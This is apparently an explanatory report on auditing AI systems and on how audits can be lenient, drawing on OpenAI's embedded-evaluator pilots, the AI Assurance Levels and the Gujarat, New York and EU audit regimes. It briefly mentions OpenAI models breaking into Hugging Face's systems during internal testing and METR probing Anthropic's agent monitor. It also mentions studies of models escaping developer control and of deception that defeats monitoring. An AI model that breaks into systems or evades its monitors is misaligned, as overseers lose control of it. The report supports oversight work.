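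Retraining matters most when checking for dangerous abilities. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small number of new training examples can undo much of that training. A refusal therefore does not show that the model is unable to help.

The argument about unlimited inputs is weaker for simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models that used 25 pieces of information to predict how stroke patients would fare. They made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, by enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times. It could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, but it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

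Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra to describe two neural networks with and without seeing their weights. Access to the weights made little difference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect description, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without. It also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance, mostly because the problem was too small, and 15% did not exist in the model. A hospital could afford such an audit, but someone would have to check every reported problem.

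White-box tools do not always help with LLMs either. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent used various tools to look for behaviours hidden in models. The most successful tools used black-box access. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. Auditors may not yet have good enough tools to take advantage of white-box access.

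Internal access can still matter for fairness, although Goyal and colleagues found that it added little there. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tested LLMs on simulated decisions about trials, credit, college admissions and medical diagnoses. They found a pattern in each model's internal numbers that represented an attribute such as gender. They removed explicit mentions of gender from the case, pushed the internal numbers towards "male" or "female", and checked whether the decision changed. The decisions often depended heavily on such attributes, even where ordinary tests that changed words in the text found little or no bias.

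Goyal and colleagues measured whether outcomes differ between groups, while Cyberey and colleagues measured whether the model relies on gender or another protected attribute. A tool could pass the first test and still treat some applicants unfairly when only indirect clues, such as hobbies, reveal their gender. Cyberey and colleagues confirmed some of the hidden bias by changing the text differently, so a better black-box test could have found that part too. An artificial push may also put a model into a state that no real applicant would cause.

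### How to give access without losing the model

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving access. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, includes that leak among its cases. The report draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had Google's support. It covers only closed frontier models and leaves out access for regulators.

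Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of each kind of access as low, medium or high. Even black-box access carries a medium risk of theft, because someone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model on them. Access to read the model's internals carries a high risk of theft, and permission to change them is the most dangerous overall. Access to training data and methods also carries a high risk, because a competitor could use them to build a similar model. Even an auditor who only reads documents can therefore leak something valuable. The ratings are based on expert judgement and published research, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

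A secure room at the company's offices can reduce the risk, because the auditor can work there with the full model but cannot take it away. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. Hurel and colleagues recommend background checks on staff, a record of every session and computers that block exports. They also suggest secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where a program can run without exposing the weights.

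Another option is a supervised interface, where the auditor sends a test to the company's servers and receives the results but never gets a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any test they like. The auditor could develop the test on a mock model before the company runs it on the real one. Some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues propose a process for companies to object to particular requests and have someone settle the dispute. They consider the design of such interfaces an unsolved problem.

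Companies can also give access in stages. An auditor might start with queries and receive more access only when the task requires it, with passwords that expire automatically when the work ends. The lie detection results suggest that an early stage could be quite limited, because the probes never received the LLMs' weights, only a summary of 256 numbers for each hidden layer, averaged over the reply. A company might share such summaries with far more auditors than it would admit to a secure room. The summaries would not be enough for every task, since detecting swapped answers also required the layer nearest the input.

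However, security measures can weaken an audit. A company that records every session learns what the auditor tests. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor could keep some tests secret until the last day, or repeat them later through an ordinary customer account.

### What outsiders can check without permission

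An outsider with a customer account and a few thousand invented applicants can compare pass rates without the vendor's help, though its terms of service may forbid this. To study real applicants, the outsider needs the tool's past decisions. The vendor could provide these records, either voluntarily or because a regulator with the right powers demands them, without revealing anything about the model's internals.

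If the product is on open sale, outsiders can also guard against swapped answers by buying access anonymously. The company does not know which queries to tamper with, so an auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. This does not work when the company runs the tests itself and hands over the results. The auditor then has to run the model independently or see enough of its internals to check the answers.

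Tests for dangerous abilities and hidden triggers need the deepest access, including permission to retrain the model. Outsiders can run these tests on closed models only if the developer gives them access, for example as embedded evaluators, or if a law requires the developer to do so.

Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend that rules specify the access, data and computing power for each kind of audit. If all auditors had the same access, either those measuring pass rates would see secrets they do not need, or those testing for dangerous abilities would have too little access. Casper and colleagues also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether an auditor who reported "no dangerous abilities found" had retrained the model or only asked it questions.

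## What do auditors and evaluators admitted by the company add?

Some evidence about an AI system exists only inside the company that makes it. A customer who tests a chatbot cannot read the company's unpublished test results, ask an engineer why a release went ahead, or try a model that only its staff use. An outsider can do these things if the company agrees or a law requires it.

Companies have given outsiders limited access for some years. OpenAI has allowed independent teams to test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such teams have mostly sent questions to a model through an external interface before its release. They could learn what the model could do, but little about how the company used and supervised it.

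### What an admitted outsider can examine

Documents are the simplest thing to share. They include internal test results, incident reports, the checklists staff used to approve a release, and safety cases (structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough). An auditor can compare these with what the company has told the public, as the ICO did with makers of recruitment tools.

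A document may describe a rule that nobody follows, so auditors also interview staff and read logs. Suppose a company's policy requires a safety team to approve every release. Staff can tell an auditor whether the team had a real chance to object, and the logs show whether approval came before or after the release. An auditor can also rerun some of the company's tests to check whether it reported only the favourable results.

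A company can switch off its filters for an admitted auditor, who can then test how the model behaves without them. If the company also provides earlier versions of the model and samples of its training data, the auditor may find out when and why a fault appeared.

A company's internal use of AI is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. AI companies use their newest models as agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. They may do so long before the public can use the models. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on the company's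 controls, such as whether it monitors agents everywhere they run.

In March 2026 a staff member from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. The staff member found several previously unknown weaknesses. Customers could not have found them because they have no access to the monitoring system.

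### Why auditors look at the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies as a whole, because an auditor can test a model correctly and still misjudge the danger. They call it an abstraction error when an auditor treats one part of a company's work as if it represented all of it. Suppose an auditor shows that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. That test would not reveal whether the company's staff use a version without the restriction, whether thieves could steal the model, or whether managers might overrule the safety team before the next release.

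Auditors would look at a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its software. They would check the company's claims about itself and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry.

The proposal covers only developers of frontier AI, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on a laboratory's model would normally fall outside it. The tool would still need its own audit, but Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a vendor is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

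### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits vary greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on a given audit. The level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whatever it is, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
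|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, sometimes a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with the option of turning filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of logs; safety cases; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Careless practices; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
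| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment; large training runs that the company has not disclosed | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, including hardware; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

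At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-4, they assume that it might be deceiving them. That level could suit an agreement between the US and China on AI safety, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

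Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. Neither was feasible when they wrote in January 2026, but they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

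The levels are based on practice in other industries and on expert judgement, so "high assurance" does not correspond to a measured error rate. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and might gain from more of it. The scale is still useful for comparing audits, because auditors who use it must say what they took on trust.

### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

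In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly supported embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to them. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Researchers quickly tried to define what such a promise should mean. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations, released an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

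- **Independence.** The company must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- **Several evaluators.** Each company should admit organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the board. The company may redact a report only to protect important interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
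- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and funding that will continue if their findings are unflattering.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, and talk to relevant staff in private.

The letter gives AEF-1, a standard the Forum published in 2025, as an example of such terms in writing. The standard defines minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, including conditions on independence, access and transparency. An evaluator can use it to report the conditions of a job alongside the findings, so that readers can see how free the evaluator was.

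The letter lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* among the standard's early uses. For that report, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. An evaluator can therefore adopt AEF-1 while the company keeps some control over what the public learns.

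### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, had published the terms of its pilot three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Those terms fall well short of what Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, recommended in September. Their paper poses seven questions about how an embedded assessment should work.

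| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | What Transluce agreed with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended | OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, documents and staff, with the same access as employees who do similar work | From a handful of models, selected tests, records of past runs and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
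| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When do assessments happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | From early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| What terms govern the work? | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection | OpenAI approves the individual evaluators; Transluce takes no payment |
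| What can they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months; the company has a narrow right to redact it | A final report that OpenAI may ask to redact, with no results on internal-only models |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body if others fail to act | OpenAI's executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

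Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will study whether models try to escape their developers' control and whether anyone could tell if they did.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo considers this right to describe the limits of its work essential to the deal.

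METR will study how models behaved during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Unlike the other three agreements, the one with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but someone who wants an independent verdict on OpenAI will probably get more from the other three.

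On the AAL scale, Apollo's pilot comes closest to AAL-2, which requires months of work, internal records and interviews. Transluce's six weeks are closer to AAL-1 in length, though Transluce will see more internal material than that level normally provides. Both are far from AAL-3, where auditors could examine anything they thought relevant.

### What the White House Accord requires

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers it asks companies to set up:

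1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

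A company could meet the third requirement by hiring a conventional auditor who gets far less access than an employee, so the Accord is a much easier promise to keep than Altman's. It is also voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it and that Trump called it "morally binding".

The six companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors may therefore start before the standards they need to audit against are ready, and they have no deadline for finishing. A company with weak standards could easily pass such an audit.

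### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports stronger criticism of the programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four can read staff discussions on Slack, the company's messaging service. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise".

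Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, the staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a safety problem might not want to raise it under those conditions, but such employees may be the best source of things an evaluator would not think to ask about.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

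A company has other reasons to be careful. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators on site may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work. What evaluators find could also damage the company's reputation or lead to lawsuits, and helping them takes staff away from other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators and keeping them away from unrelated operations.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A time-limited delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that criminals could use.

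The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. A company may not want competitors to know how good its next model is, but dangers from internal use were one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, and everyone else will have to trust the committee to act on them.

On balance, OpenAI has not given the access Altman promised. The pilots do let outsiders study things no customer can see, and a six-week trial could be a sensible start. The assessment planned for early 2027 should show whether OpenAI meant the narrow terms to be temporary.

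### Why access is not enough

Evaluators do not learn whether a company is safe just by being admitted to its offices. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

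More access would have solved only some of these problems. Evaluators also need enough people, enough time and methods that work. Looking inside a model is of limited use if evaluators cannot interpret what they find with the available tools, as with the lie detectors that failed on new kinds of lie. When a company selects the documents, an evaluator may read them all carefully and still get a misleading picture.

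Access lets evaluators run tests they otherwise couldn't. METR could attack Anthropic's monitoring system and see what happened, so it did not have to trust the company's description of it. Each weakness it found was direct evidence of a fault, but finding none would have been much weaker evidence that the system worked.

Readers should therefore give more weight to tests that evaluators ran themselves than to their reviews of the company's results. Transluce will do both, because it can use some of its own tools and tests on the models it receives. It has also promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will know what evidence is missing.

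### Can evaluators be frank if they want to come back?

OpenAI chose the four organisations it admitted and decides whether Transluce gets more access during the pilot. The two have not settled the details of the 2027 assessment. An evaluator in this position has some reason to avoid upsetting the company, even without a threat. Transluce refuses payment, which removes one kind of pressure, but an organisation that specialises in studying leading AI models still needs access to them for much of its work.

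There may also be few alternative evaluators. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research had carried out several joint studies with OpenAI before its pilot. This experience makes evaluators better at the job, but it also means that the same small group may judge much of the industry, while an unknown team with a different method struggles to get access.

So far, evaluators have been willing to publish uncomfortable findings. In November 2026 METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close the top companies are to AI that can build its successors by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation. One report does not prove that evaluators always speak freely, and outsiders would not know if someone had left out a criticism.

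The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would reduce the pressure. If each company had several evaluators, one evaluator's silence would matter less, and evaluators with secure funding could more easily risk losing a company's favour. The right to publish a company's refusals would also give the company a reason to agree to reasonable requests. But a company can accept or reject most of these protections.

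Other industries have stronger arrangements. Charnock and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production work on site under laws that provide for it, so they do not depend on an invitation. Illinois has moved in this direction by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, although the developers still hire the auditors themselves.

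## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A company that commissions an audit usually picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor who wants the work again therefore gains from a lenient report, even if the company never asks for one. Companies can also compare auditors before choosing one, so a reputation for leniency may attract clients.

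It is hard to tell how much this distorts audits, because usually nobody knows what an honest auditor would have reported. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found this out for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat by sending a second team to repeat the auditors' measurements.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and sends the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, the regulator could strike off any who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants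 chose and paid their own auditors. They paid 24,000 rupees on average, then about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one, with four changes:

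1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

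Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, including 73% that only just met it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this share to roughly 5%.

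About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how far readings typically are from their average.) A few very high readings under the old system account for part of that gap, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off the utilities when a reading was more than ten times the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

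Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Separating their effects would have required groups of plants with different combinations of the changes. Four changes make 16 possible combinations, which would have left only about 30 plants in each group.

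The changes may also depend on each other. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone re-checks their work. A randomly assigned auditor will still skimp on measurements if the fee does not cover them.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform did not succeed just by attracting better firms. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy began to affect their pay. This suggests the bonus helped, but Duflo and colleagues did not introduce it at random, so something else may have changed at the same time.

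### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, the same comparison that the four-fifths rule uses.

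The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. However, someone might use the figure to help them sue under other discrimination laws.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for other kinds of work.

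The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

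### Why so few audits appeared

Auditors' wish to please their clients cannot explain most of this, because there is no report to soften when an employer never hires an auditor. Part of the explanation is that the law is narrow. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Two employers could use the same résumé scorer and only one would need an audit. The audits are narrow too, covering race and sex but not age or disability.

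Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 that answered a survey for the study, 23 said it did not. When an employer has posted no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the law or has no covered tool, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 5% figure therefore does not measure how many employers obey the law.

Weak enforcement gave employers little reason to be cautious. Wright and colleagues thought the department could act only on complaints. The Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations on its own initiative but rarely did. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

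Auditors' incentives might still have affected the published audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Lenient auditing could produce such good results, but so could employers publishing only favourable reports. Interviews with people in the audit industry support the second explanation. Interviewees said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. The auditors in those cases may have been honest.

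The law also gives auditors a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law leaves open how they should get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect and how they should interpret it. An audit may even leave out records from certain periods, as long as the report discloses this. The Comptroller's 17 potential problems included doubts about auditors' independence, but nobody has repeated a sample of the audits on the same records, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so there is no good estimate of how often these auditors are too lenient.

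### Audits of large platforms in the EU

More evidence comes from the yearly audits that large platforms and search engines must commission under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act. These audits cover the AI that recommends videos and posts. OpenAI will soon have to commission one for ChatGPT.

Three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The auditors did find faults. 18 of the 19 platforms received adverse or qualified opinions, meaning that the auditor found a failure or had reservations, according to *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact. In the second round, auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation rules, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services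 Act audit reports*.

Auditors were much less critical of how platforms met the Act's broadest duties, which are to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert found that most conclusions on these duties were positive, sometimes with comments, and that auditors mainly checked whether a platform had documented its procedures. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. In at least three audits, the auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

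X was the only platform to receive negative conclusions on these duties. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the next round. BDO gave no conclusion on any duty that the European Commission was investigating, so X no longer had a current negative opinion on those duties.

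X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. But a company could also change auditors to get rid of a critical one. Of the 19 platforms, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that auditors have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Either way, the platforms under the most suspicion get the least scrutiny from their auditors. Another critique, DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), objects to auditors' "apparent reluctance to interpret the law". Interpreting it is difficult, because there are no settled benchmarks for managing a systemic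 risk well.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. KPMG admitted that it lacked the evidence to tell whether TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the audit period, and it gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion. It wrote that it had confirmed "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube correctly separates children from adults, but it published no method or error rate. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted the ages users gave when they signed up.

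An auditor who admits uncertainty may therefore be worse for a client than one who confidently makes an unsupported claim. Four reports are too few to show how common this is, and the confidential versions may contain evidence missing from the public ones. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audits of 19 platforms and search engines and also found significant problems, in this case with how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

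Auditors may have been lenient because the platforms paid them, but vague rules and fear of legal trouble could also explain the reports. Vague rules also make leniency safer for auditors, because a generous conclusion is hard to prove wrong.

### What the remedies would cost

Governments could change how companies choose and pay auditors, or make it riskier for auditors to file false reports.

| Remedy | What it would change | Main cost or drawback |
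|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a public body | Companies could not shop for a lenient auditor | The public body needs staff who know which auditor suits which system |
| Pooled funding | Auditors would be paid from a common fund | Someone has to collect the money and decide each company's share |
| Fixed fees | Auditors could not win work by offering a cheap, careless audit | A single fee may be too low for complex systems and too high for simple ones |
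| Rotation | No auditor could depend on one client for many years | Each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors could not move straight into a job with a client | Fewer specialists may want to become auditors |
| Re-checks by a regulator | Auditors would risk discovery if they filed a false report | The regulator needs its own testers and pays for some work twice |
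| Liability for false reports | Auditors could lose money or their licence | Fees may rise, and cautious auditors may refuse to reach conclusions |

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors were rotated and could lose their licences, but they still filed false reports. The threat meant little because hardly anyone checked their work. Liability could also worsen the problem with the EU audits, where auditors already seem to avoid conclusions that might get them into trouble. A law could reduce that risk by punishing auditors for inventing evidence or failing to disclose gaps, but not for honest judgements that turn out to be wrong.

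Financial auditing has relied more on supervision than on changing who pays. After a series of accounting scandals, the US created a body in 2002 to inspect and fine the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the country's financial regulator also wanted compulsory rotation of auditors, but it did not become law. Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that payment matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

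The strongest case is for assigning auditors to companies, re-checking some of their audits and setting a fee that covers the work. If a regulator repeated one audit in five and each repeat cost as much as the original, the total cost of auditing would rise by 20%. On Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 to the cost of the most basic audit of a frontier AI company. Re-checking an audit of a hiring system would cost far less, because the regulator could recalculate the impact ratios from the same records.

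Rotation is harder to recommend for complex AI systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor needs a long time to get to know a client, assignments should last more than a year. For example, a public body could assign an auditor for three years and bar the company from dismissing it early.

### Would the Gujarat reforms work for AI?

Auditors in any industry are about equally tempted to please a paying client, but false reports are easier to detect in some industries than in others. In Gujarat the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the engineers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same equipment. If the engineers' readings were consistently far higher than an auditor's, the most likely explanation was a false report.

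Hiring audits come closest to this. The impact ratio has a fixed formula, so a second auditor with the same records should get the same answer. The regulator would have to make employers keep those records, because repeating the test a month later might mean testing a different model. Local Law 144 does not penalise a biased tool, so New York would also need to decide what happens when a ratio is bad. Honest reports changed the behaviour of Gujarat's worst polluters because the regulator punished them.

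Two honest auditors assessing systemic risks or dangerous abilities can reach different conclusions because they chose different tests. A bonus for accuracy could then do harm, since auditors would earn more by copying the regulator's method than by finding something the regulator had missed. Re-checks would still be useful for narrower questions, such as whether the auditor ran the reported tests and whether the results support the conclusion. The regulator could also run its own tests, for example by creating accounts that pose as children and recording the adverts shown to them. Solarova and colleagues propose this kind of test for the EU audits.

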